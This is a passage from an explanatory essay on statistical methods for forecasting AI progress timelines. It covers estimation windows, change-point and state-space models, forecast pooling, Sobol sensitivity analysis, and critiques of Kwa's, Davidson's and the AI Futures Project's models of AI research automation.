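The simplest way to allow for change is to estimate g from recent data and ignore the rest. This reduces the bias from outdated readings but leaves fewer readings to average. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that keeping some data from before a break (a sudden, lasting change in a relationship) is often better.

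Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for a series whose average jumps once:

expected squared error = 1 + λ²((n − k)/n)² + 1/n

The forecaster predicts the next reading by averaging the last n readings, k of which came after the jump. λ is the size of the jump divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the error is in units of the noise variance. The 1 is the noise in the next reading, which no choice of n can remove. The middle term is the bias from readings taken before the jump, and 1/n is the random error in the average.

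Suppose there have been four readings since the jump. Using only those gives an expected squared error of 1.25. Adding the four readings from before the jump lowers the error to 1.19 if the jump was half the size of the noise, but raises it to 2.13 if the jump was twice the size of the noise. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data help most when the change was small and recent, and when the older readings were less noisy than the new ones.

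A forecaster seldom knows the date or size of the change. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 readings, a standard test placed a small change at reading 16 on average, when it was at reading 25. It placed some larger changes at reading 62 instead of 75. Estimating the date and then using only later data worked well for large changes. For some small ones, averaging forecasts made from many windows of data, without estimating the date, worked better.

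Averaging over windows is a useful kind of pooling when you don't know when conditions changed. Pesaran and Pick calculate that, for a series of 100 readings in which the last ten follow a jump as large as the noise, it lowers the expected squared error to about 1.5, from 1.82 when using all the data. If there was no jump, it raises the error by less than 0.01. Using only the last ten readings would give an error of 1.1, but this requires knowing when the jump happened. When the date had to be estimated, averaging over windows did better for jumps smaller than the noise.

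METR's doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days come from three time windows in the same record. Averaging the growth rates they imply gives a doubling time of about 127 days. That average is a reasonable hedge only for someone who has no idea whether the trend changed in 2024.

Over a very short window, a jump can look like a trend. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The gain over working without AI grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability scores. Correcting for that jump matters more than any refinement of the curve between the two surveys.

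Discounting is a smoother alternative to a window. Each reading gets γ times the weight of the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. With quarterly readings and weights that halve every year, γ is 0.84. The estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 12 readings, but the data behind it are more than five quarters old on average. If growth is rising steadily, the estimate lags by that much. Halving the weights every quarter reduces the lag to one quarter, but makes the estimate only as precise as an average of three readings. Pesaran and Pick warn that the result depends heavily on the choice of discount.

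### Change points and regimes

A change-point model estimates when a trend changed, along with the trends before and after the change. The clearest recent example is *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing and designing experiments. *TasteVal* tested each model release date that left at least three models on either side as a possible break. For each date, it fitted separate trend lines before and after, and calculated how much better two lines fitted than one. It placed the break at the date where the fit improved most.

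Searching many dates makes a break look more convincing than it is, because the best date will often fit well by luck. The researchers therefore used simulated data to check how often chance would produce such an improvement in fit. On one of their measures, the best date was 11 December 2025, but the p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single line. A second measure had its break on the same date, and for that one they used two lines. When they calculated the uncertainty in the new doubling time, they chose the break date again in each simulated dataset. Forecasters should do the same, since treating the date as known would make the new rate look more certain than it is.

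*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a change point to a scale that combines many benchmarks. The best-fitting date is April 2024, when growth rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold threshold that the paper uses for detection. A threshold is useful for deciding whether to announce a break, but a forecast should not change abruptly because an estimate moves from 1.95 to 2.0. A better approach is to run the model both with and without the break and weight the results by how well the evidence supports each.

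The discussion so far covers only past breaks. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs before the outcome they are predicting. That is reasonable for the next reading, but a forecast for the next decade also needs a probability of further breaks and a distribution for their size. If breaks happen once every five years on average, and change g by an amount centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.45, total progress has the same standard deviation as with steady drift at q = 0.2. The distribution has a different shape, because g stays the same for the first two years in about two thirds of the runs. The record of AI progress contains too few clear breaks to estimate well how often they happen or how large they are.

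In a regime-switching model, growth moves between a few recurring states. Suppose growth is 1.6 OOM a year in fast periods and 0.8 in slow ones, with a 25% chance each year of switching from one to the other. If this year is fast, expected growth is 1.6 this year, 1.4 next year and 1.3 the year after, approaching 1.2 in the long run. Expected progress over five years is 6.8 OOM, compared with 8 if the fast period never ended.

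This method suits a quantity that has been through each state several times, as economies have been through booms and recessions. AI may have had only one clear change of pace since 2019, so the switching probabilities would be guesses. The method also cannot produce a growth rate outside the states the forecaster chose.

### State-space models

A state-space model separates the true rate from the measurements of it. The simplest version has two equations:

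measured rate = true rate + measurement error

true rate this year = true rate last year + random change

The random change has standard deviation q, as in the formula for drift. The usual method for estimating the true rate is the Kalman filter, which alternates between widening the estimate as time passes and narrowing it when a new measurement arrives. The weight on a new measurement is

variance of the widened estimate / (variance of the widened estimate + variance of the measurement error)

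The readings for 2022, 2024 and 2026 are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 OOM a year, each with a variance of 0.04, and q is 0.2. Two years of drift add 0.08 to the variance of the 2022 reading, for a total of 0.12. The 2024 reading therefore gets a weight of 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%, which moves the estimate from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers its variance to 0.03. Two more years of drift raise the variance to 0.11. The 2026 reading then gets a weight of 73%, and the estimate becomes 1.28 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 0.17. At that rate, a gap of 6 OOM would take 4.7 years to close.

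The three readings get weights of 7%, 20% and 73%, so this is a form of discounting. Unlike ordinary discounting, the model derives the discount from the size of the drift and the measurement errors, and it can handle readings that have different errors or arrive at irregular intervals. It also gives a distribution for future rates, which windows and discounting alone do not.

Its weakness is that the forecaster has to supply q. If q is zero, the estimate is the plain average of 1.07, and if q is 0.5, it is 1.37. Three readings are too few to determine q. Even if the true rate never changed, errors of 0.2 would produce readings at least this scattered about one time in ten. A statistical fit to so few readings can easily give a q near zero, which brings back the fixed rate the forecaster was trying to avoid. It is safer to choose several plausible values of q and show the estimate for each.

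When a measuring scale changes, as it did when METR revised its tasks, a filter that mixes old and new figures would show part of the revision as a change in the rate of progress. The forecaster should either convert every figure to the new scale or start a new series.

The simple version also projects no further acceleration, so its central estimate for every future year is 1.28, even though each reading was higher than the last. Extrapolating the rise requires a third equation, for the rate of acceleration, which is even harder to estimate from a short record.

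### Combining different models after a break

Economists have long noticed that averages of forecasts do well when the economy is changing. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) attributes much of this success to sudden shifts in the average level of a variable. Suppose one model relies on interest rates and another on wages. A shift in interest rates spoils the first model's forecasts, and a later shift in wages spoils the second's. The average may not be the best forecast in either period, but it can beat both models over the two periods together.

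The same argument counts against weighting models by their past accuracy. A model may have a good record only because the variables it depends on have not shifted yet, in which case it gets the most weight just before it fails.

Averaging protects much less against an event that affects every model. Hendry and Clements note that if an unexpected break comes after forecasters have published, their forecasts usually all miss in the same direction. Averaging the AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting the Automated Coder would help if a change in how companies charge for AI distorted the revenue method, but not if effective compute grew more slowly than all three assume.

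Hendry and Clements re-examine an old comparison of a linear and an exponential trend as forecasts of British gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. The choice between the two trends resembles those AI forecasters face. The squared errors add up to 263 for the linear trend and 84 for the exponential. A combination with 16% of the weight on the linear trend does slightly better, at 79, because the linear forecasts tended to be too low and the exponential ones too high.

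Correcting the errors directly works better than averaging them out. When Hendry and Clements adjusted each forecast by its average past error, the exponential trend alone scored 77, and mixing in any of the adjusted linear forecast made the score worse. When they used each trend to predict only the change from one year to the next, the exponential trend scored 59.

An AI forecaster can start from the latest measured level of capability instead of the fitted trend line. If the last few AI models are all above the line, a forecast that returns to it will probably be too low. But if only the newest model is above the line, nobody can yet tell a real shift from a measurement error, and starting from that point would carry any error into every later year of the forecast.

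### Modelling the cause of the change

The methods so far treat changes in g as random. A forecaster who knows what drives progress can forecast that instead. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) do this for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

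In the long run, this makes algorithmic progress proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of total research compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, so does time horizon growth. In the running example, g is 1.2 OOM a year, with 0.7 from compute and 0.5 from algorithms. Halving compute growth lowers the compute part to 0.35 and the algorithmic part to 0.25, so g falls to 0.6. A forecaster who left the algorithmic part at 0.5 would get 0.85. If the slowdown begins after two years, a gap of 6 OOM takes eight years to close when g falls to 0.6, but 6.2 years when it falls to 0.85.

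Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the projected arrival of an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the higher standard takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth slows.

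Whitfill and colleagues also checked one of the model's implications, that the time horizon should grow as a fixed power of training compute when the algorithms are the same. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But two families are not much evidence, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive.

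The formula assumes that the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth stays constant. The justification given is that both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. That now looks doubtful, because growth in METR's time horizon appears to have sped up in 2024 without a matching acceleration in training compute. A ratio calculated from the full period would be too low for the recent data, and a ratio calculated from the recent data might not last.

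The model also assumes that compute rather than research labour limits algorithmic progress. This rules out an explosion in which AI researchers improve software on a fixed supply of chips, so the forecast applies only until something like that begins. Modelling a cause still requires judgement, but a forecaster can check compute growth against budgets and chip production. An abstract drift of 0.2 a year is harder to check.

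### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Some forecasters expect the doubling time itself to follow a pattern. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. Ten doublings take 40 months if the pace is constant, 26 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 64 months if each is 10% longer. A 10% change from one doubling to the next is hard to detect in noisy data, but over ten doublings the slowest case takes about two and a half times as long as the fastest.

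Acceleration changes a forecast less when fewer doublings remain. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model needs about 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the total falls to 18 months. A forecaster who is unsure about acceleration therefore has a reason to prefer a measure on which the milestone is only a few doublings away.

When r is 0.9, twenty doublings take 35 months and thirty take 38. The total never exceeds 40 months (4 / 0.1), so infinitely many doublings fit within the time that ten take at a constant pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same behaviour in hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, and suggests that self-improving AI could in principle cause faster-than-exponential growth.

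An infinite time horizon could mean that an AI can complete tasks of any length, but infinite effective compute is meaningless, so the model needs a limit. This could be a shortest possible doubling time, set by how long it takes to train and test a new AI. If that minimum is two months, ten doublings take 27 months instead of 26, and twenty take 47 instead of 35. The limit can therefore largely determine when the model reaches distant milestones, though it hardly affects near ones.

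Growth may also flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for the abilities of the underlying models and another for the gains from reasoning at length. Together, these curves fit the data more closely than an exponential does. The curve for the underlying models began to level off just after September 2024, and the paper projected that the reasoning curve would soon do the same. Overall capability would then plateau unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

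A closer fit to past data is weak evidence for a plateau that nobody has observed, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Since that paper appeared in February 2026, METR has estimated that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours and has found faster progress at Anthropic. These findings make a plateau in early 2026 unlikely, but a later one is still possible. A forecast should include some runs in which growth slows, rather than rely only on the best-fitting curve.

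### Which inputs can be pooled

It makes sense to pool estimates as a fixed value when the quantity does not change during the forecast, even if its value is unknown. Estimates of current conditions can be pooled if they come from the same period. An input that will change before the milestone needs a model of how it changes.

| Input | How to treat it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in a past training run | Pool as a fixed value | The estimates use the same definition of the run |
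| Effective compute that a milestone requires | Pool as a fixed value, usually as rival hypotheses | The milestone and the reference date for algorithms stay the same |
| Current coding uplift | Pool within one period | The estimates cover similar AI systems and workplaces |
| Current rate of algorithmic progress | Pool within one period | The estimates use similar tasks and scales of training |
| Capability gained per OOM of effective compute | Pool within one period, then model its path | The capability scale has not changed |
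| Future growth of compute and algorithms | Model the path | The starting values come from recent data |
| AI's future effect on the pace of research | Model the path | The model includes a limit on the speed-up |

The requirement is fixed, but the gap D shrinks as developers make progress. A forecaster therefore has to reduce a 2024 estimate of the gap by the progress since then before pooling it with a newer one. A requirement derived from a trend in benchmark scores also depends on the link between compute and capability, so it has to be estimated again when that link changes.

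The pool supplies the starting value for the inputs that change. Each run of the simulation draws a gap and a current growth rate, changes the rate from year to year according to the chosen model, and adds up the growth until it covers the gap. If the runs include several models of change, such as drift, sudden breaks and a slowdown in compute, the forecaster has to weight the models too.

Letting the rate drift matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. With the values of s and q used here, it widens the spread of progress by about 20% after two years and 77% after ten. A static pool of recent estimates is therefore acceptable for a milestone expected within a year or two. But the link between compute and capability appears to have changed by about a factor of two around 2024, so a pooled estimate of it should include a chance of another such change, even for a short forecast.

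## Finding which ranges decide the forecast

A timeline model may need dozens of input ranges, but a few of them usually account for most of the spread in the forecast. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that spread comes from each input. It helps a forecaster decide which guesses to check first and which data to collect.

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and hold the others at their medians. In the lognormal example used for the Monte Carlo simulation, D has a median of 6 OOM and a 90% range of 2 to 18, and g has a median of 1.2 OOM a year and a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.8. The gap, D, matters more, because moving it across its range changes the wait from 1.7 to 15 years, while moving g across its range changes the wait from 7.5 to 3.3 years.

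This method misses interactions, which are cases where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With D at its median, raising g from the bottom of its range to the top shortens the forecast by 4.2 years. With D at 18 OOM, the same change shortens it by 12.5 years, and with D at 2 OOM, by only 1.4.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure an input's influence while all the other inputs vary too. If Y is the model's output and X is one input, then

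first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output when X has a particular value. The more this average changes with X, the higher the index. As *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains, the index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if X were known exactly.

The first-order index leaves out interactions. The total-effect index, which *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) credits to Homma and Saltelli, includes them:

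total-effect index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

Here the forecaster fixes every input except X, measures the variance that remains, and averages it over many settings of the other inputs.

If the inputs are independent, their first-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the share due to interactions. The total effects add up to at least 1, because an interaction between D and g counts towards both. A forecaster can safely fix an input at a single number if its total effect is near zero. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, since the input may still matter in combination with others.

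A forecaster can estimate both indices by simulation, using methods such as Jansen's, which *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) mentions. To estimate the total effect of X, the forecaster runs the model on many pairs of draws that differ only in X, then divides half the average squared difference between the paired results by the total variance. For the first-order index, the pairs share X and differ in everything else, and the forecaster divides the covariance of their results by the total variance. With 1,000 base draws, a common design needs about 10,000 runs for a model with 8 inputs and 35,000 for one with 33.

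### The gap and the growth rate

When D and g are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up to the variance of ln T:

variance of ln T = 0.446 + 0.061 = 0.507

The first term comes from D and makes up 88% of the total. The growth rate supplies the other 12%, and there is no interaction. The shares change if the forecaster asks about the wait in years, or about the chance of an early arrival:

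| Output | D alone | g alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the wait | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Wait in years | 85.2% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Whether the wait is under 2.5 years | 64.8% | 5.7% | 29.5% |

For the early-arrival question, the growth rate g has a first-order index of about 6% but a total effect of 35%, because its influence depends on the size of the gap. No plausible growth rate closes an 18 OOM gap within 2.5 years, but the growth rate determines whether a 3 OOM gap closes in that time. A forecaster should therefore calculate the indices for the output that people will use.

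The shares no longer add up to 100% when the inputs are correlated. With the correlation of +0.8 from the earlier example, the first-order indices for ln T are 91% for D and 34% for g, because learning either input also reveals something about the other. *Modeling late-time sensitivity to initial conditions in Boussinesq Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2025), a study of turbulent fluids, notes that the indices also work for groups of inputs, so a forecaster can treat linked inputs as one. Modeling what links them is often more informative. If an uncertain estimate of past algorithmic progress affects both D and g, the forecaster can make that estimate an input.

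### A narrow range hides an input

The 88% share depends on the ranges the forecaster chose. If g had the same factor-of-3 range as D, each would account for half the variance of ln T. If g were a single number, D would account for all of it. The formula, and therefore g's effect on the wait, is the same in all three cases.

Sensitivity analysis therefore can't detect an input whose range is too narrow. Suppose the true growth rate is 0.6 OOM a year, below the stated range of 0.8 to 1.8. The wait is then twice as long as the forecaster would calculate from the median, yet the analysis still attributes only 12% of the variance to g. A forecaster who relied on that result would spend their time checking D instead. In Cotra's Bio Anchors, the compute requirement had the widest range, but the serious error was in algorithmic progress.

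One safeguard is to change the ranges and rerun the simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's takeoff model, does this for one input by offering a second simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. It also ranks the parameters by importance, in what Epoch AI calls a superficial sensitivity analysis. A forecaster could try different ranges for every input whose range is suspiciously narrow, starting with the inputs that have no range at all.

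### The parameter that moves a date by 21 years

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but one of them alone could move the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049, according to Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute that an AC requires, and this parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The 2049 date assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

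The effect is large because the milestone was many doublings away. The median time horizon the model required was about 125 years of human work. Suppose the current horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows the total wait in months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Required time horizon | Doublings | 10% less | Same | 10% more |
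|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 125 working years | 14.3 | 31 | 57 | 117 |

The choice of acceleration changes the wait by more than seven years with the 125-year requirement, but hardly matters with the one-month requirement. Its effect also depends on the doubling time. Kokotajlo found that removing the acceleration, with his other parameter values unchanged, delayed the AC's forecast arrival from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with recent data, the forecast was 2030 without any acceleration.

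The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. An AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. A reader objected that even a superintelligent AI is a finite system, so its horizon would also be finite. One of the forecasters agreed that exponentials are generally much more common but still preferred an accelerating trend for time horizons. Even if he is right, the argument only implies that the trend must accelerate eventually, while the forecast depends on how much it accelerates over the next 14 doublings.

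### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin this parameter down, so his model doesn't use it. It predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, from two relationships. The first describes how fast software improves:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

S is the efficiency of the software, L is human labour and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI handles half of the tasks, the remaining ones each get twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. β sets how quickly research gets harder. For the same research effort, a tenfold improvement in software divides the growth rate by ten if β is 1, but only by two if β is 0.3.

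The second relationship links automation to effective compute, C × S:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/v (higher means slower automation) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
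| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Each range becomes a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from the lower limit to a peak and then falls linearly to the upper limit. Values outside the limits have zero probability. Kwa draws the inputs independently.

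The median run reaches 99% automation in the second half of 2032. In most runs, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. To see which inputs matter, Kwa fixed one at a time and let the others vary, much as one would to calculate a first-order index. High β and slow automation delayed 99% automation most. Labour's share had little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model, so progress is fast whichever counts for more.

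The speed of automation matters because it sets the gap D. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's starting range, to 99% multiplies f / (1 − f) by 165. This takes 2.2/v OOM of effective compute, or 3.3 to 9.3 OOM. Effective compute initially grows by 13x (5 × 2.6), or 1.1 OOM, a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 3 to 8.5 years. The middle of the range gives September 2031, about a year before the full model's median.

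In Kwa's results, slow automation alone can push the median date to 2036, although he concludes that a date after 2036 also requires a high β. The median reaches 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, with β drawn from its full range. If his triangular distribution is symmetric, about 10% of the draws have a 1/v that high, and at least half of those would put the date after 2036.

### Whether a simpler model confirms a complex one

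Kwa says the AI Futures Model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications", which is true in a limited sense. He left out the separate treatment of research taste and the possibility of AI automating every coding task, and still got a date in the early 2030s, so a forecaster can worry less about those details.

The agreement is much weaker evidence for the date itself. Kwa describes his ranges as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". His path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and both models use an S-shaped curve for automation and similar equations for software research. If those shared guesses are wrong, both models will be wrong in the same direction.

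Kwa's model also leaves out the acceleration parameter, which determines whether the larger model gives 2028 or 2049. It therefore can't produce the 2049 scenario or show which date is right. The milestones also differ, since Kwa forecasts 99% automation of all AI research and the AC involves only coding.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis also leaves out the inputs he holds fixed. He names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties in AI timelines, but he sets the rate of progress at a single value, 5x a year. If software efficiency grew by 2.8x a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues found for language models, the rough calculation above would give 7.3 years instead of 5.7. Kwa also uses a single path for compute. A commenter who experimented with the model found that the path of compute and the shape of the automation curve had a large effect, while adding economic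 bottlenecks delayed the date by perhaps two years.

One of the AI Futures forecasters called the model implausibly confident about 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. But he objected to widening a model's ranges just to match that view, because the extra doubt may concern factors outside the model. That is reasonable, as long as people who quote the model's range also mention the extra doubt.

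As with the three routes to the AC, a better test would have other people choose the inputs independently. It would also use other automation curves. In Kwa's curve, the share of work left for humans eventually falls by the same factor with every OOM of effective compute, and nobody has data on whether the last few per cent of tasks will follow that pattern.

### Where new data would help most

First-order indices can help decide which data to collect. Learning D exactly would shrink the 90% range for the wait from a factor of 3.2 on either side of the median to a factor of 1.5. Learning g exactly would shrink it only to a factor of 3.

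Nobody can learn D exactly before the milestone arrives, so we should compare studies that people could carry out. A study that removed 14% of the variance of ln D would narrow the forecast as much as a perfect measurement of g. But if the best available study of D would remove only 5% of that variance, and better records could remove half the variance of ln g, the records would narrow the forecast more.

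How much a measurement narrows the forecast can also differ from how much it improves a decision. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of being able to choose after seeing the result. It is zero if no possible result would change the choice. Suppose a government will pay for a precaution only if the chance of arrival within 2.5 years is at least 10%. The current estimate is 17%, so it would pay. If it learned that g was 0.8 OOM a year, the chance would fall to 5% and it would save the money. Any g below about 1.02 would bring the chance below 10%, and there is a 25% chance that g is that low. Measuring g could therefore be valuable, even though g accounts for only 12% of the variance of ln T.

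With a threshold of 50%, the same measurement would be almost worthless. Without it, the government would decide not to pay, and it would reverse that decision only if g turned out to exceed 2.4 OOM a year, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening.

Kwa suggests several ways to measure v, the speed of automation, which is one of the two most influential inputs in his own model. Researchers could repeat uplift studies over time, count how many tasks AI takes over each year, or give older AI models the work that people now give to newer ones. These measurements would narrow the estimate of v but do little to narrow that of β, which describes how quickly software research gets harder.

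### Replacing a parameter that nobody can estimate

If forecasters can't measure an influential parameter, they can sometimes rebuild the model around one they can measure. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, one of the AI Futures forecasters wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better than METR's time-horizon trend. By August, the AI Futures Project had added uplift to its model and given it the most weight.

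The simple version of the uplift method shows what this replacement achieves:

months to AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, A is the uplift at the AC and d is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months gave 21 months. Changing A to 10x gives 16 months and changing it to 32x gives 25, so even a threefold disagreement about A moves the date by only nine months. u and d matter more. Changing u to 1.2x gives 33 months and changing it to 4x gives 13. Changing d to 3.5 months gives 15 months and changing it to 9 gives 38.

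Kwa's February model contains the same trend. Its labour uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f), which grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. At the middle of Kwa's range for v, it initially doubles about every nine months. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time corresponds to a 1/v of about 1.5, the fast end of Kwa's range. The comparison is rough because Kwa's uplift covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but they seem to disagree about speed more than you would guess from their dates.

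When Kwa first proposed uplift as a replacement, one of the AI Futures forecasters doubted that it would give much tighter ranges, because no one knew much about current uplift or its trend. The two later agreed that it could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026. Kwa had supported it with a rough calculation. An uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026 implies 37.5% automation, and he thought automation was at most 20% a year earlier. If f / (1 − f) kept growing at that pace, automation would reach 99% in 5.8 years.

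Small changes to these inputs change the answer a lot. The 1.6x came from the AI Futures website, and the forecaster later corrected it to 1.8x, which shortens the wait to 4.1 years. If automation a year earlier had been 30% instead of 20%, the original 1.6x would give a wait of 15 years. Two imprecise measurements a year apart are weak evidence of a growth rate, so the advantage of uplift depends on repeating the same study over a longer period. Until those studies exist, a forecaster who drops the acceleration parameter should give the new inputs ranges wide enough to reflect how little anyone has measured.

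Kwa had more success in July, when he replaced coding speed with total code output. His estimate of researcher uplift then barely depended on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which is hard to measure. If AI makes coding eight times faster per hour, researcher uplift is 2.2x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5x with an elasticity of 2. If researchers instead produce eight times as much code in total, uplift is 2.75x and 2.91x at those same elasticities. The elasticity matters less because total output already reflects how researchers have moved their time towards or away from coding.

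This stability is partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity nearly vanishes when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, close to the observed 8. At a factor of 30, the same approximation makes the estimate almost 30 times as sensitive to the elasticity as it is at 8. A replacement that works well with today's data may therefore need another check when the data change.

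## Testing the model against what happened

Nobody can check a timeline model's main prediction until the milestone arrives or the date passes, but four other tests give results sooner. A forecaster can ask what the inputs imply about AI today, whether the model would have reproduced the past, whether its inputs and interim predictions came true, and whether later revisions were about as large as the stated uncertainty allowed. Two well-known forecasts are old enough for most of these tests: Cotra's Bio Anchors, from 2020, and the timeline model that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*.

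### What the inputs imply about today

Inputs that look reasonable one at a time can together imply something false about the present. In Davidson's takeoff model, full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and automating 1% of tasks takes about a million times less, or 10^30. John Crox, who updated the model in 2025, put the strongest AI systems of late 2024 at roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. By Davidson's figures, they had a thousandth of the compute needed to automate even 1% of tasks. But Crox thought companies could already use them to automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. He settled on 2.5% and kept the gap between 1% and full automation the same, which lowered the requirement for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

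The check is only as reliable as the estimate of the present, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. He also applied a figure for AI research to the whole economy, although AI research may be easier to automate than most work. But the estimate doesn't have to be precise. If he had chosen 1% instead of 2.5%, the requirement would have been about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, only 0.4 OOM higher.

The AI 2027 timeline model did worse on this kind of test. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). One of its methods extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, and gave a little under half of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in a critique that this curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, whatever the starting time horizon.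 If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that happens after 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months.

One forecaster set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a time horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours. That is ten doublings above the model's starting value of 15 minutes, and the curve covers them in 29 months. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, the threshold would be 46 doublings away, but the wait would rise only to 45 months. With a constant doubling time, the wait would rise from under four years to 17. When someone ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

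The test shows that the accelerating curve hardly depended on the starting time horizon, which METR had measured. It depended mostly on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, and the forecasters gave the 10% no range until a later version. Nobody believes that AI started at 15 nanoseconds, and a curve that fails over 46 doublings may still be a fair approximation over ten.

titotal also ran the model's formula for AI's effect on research backwards. The forecasters had set the speed-up at about 1.1x for 2025 and let it grow as AI approached the milestone. For 2022, the same formula gave about 0.6x, as if AI assistance had been slowing research down. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024. To get 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025, the formula would have allowed a speed-up of only 1.17x by the time a superhuman coder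 arrived. The authors replied that they hadn't had time to examine this criticism closely, but that the modelled speed-up seemed reasonable to them.

### Whether the model reproduces the past

A forecaster can also start a model at an earlier date and compare its output with what happened next. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's current scale. If time horizons had doubled every 207 days from there, which is METR's estimate for the full record, they would have reached about two hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even this gap understates the long-run trend's error as a forecast, because the 207-day estimate uses data from the later models.

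Matching past data proves little when the data are sparse. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by leaving out one data point or another, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

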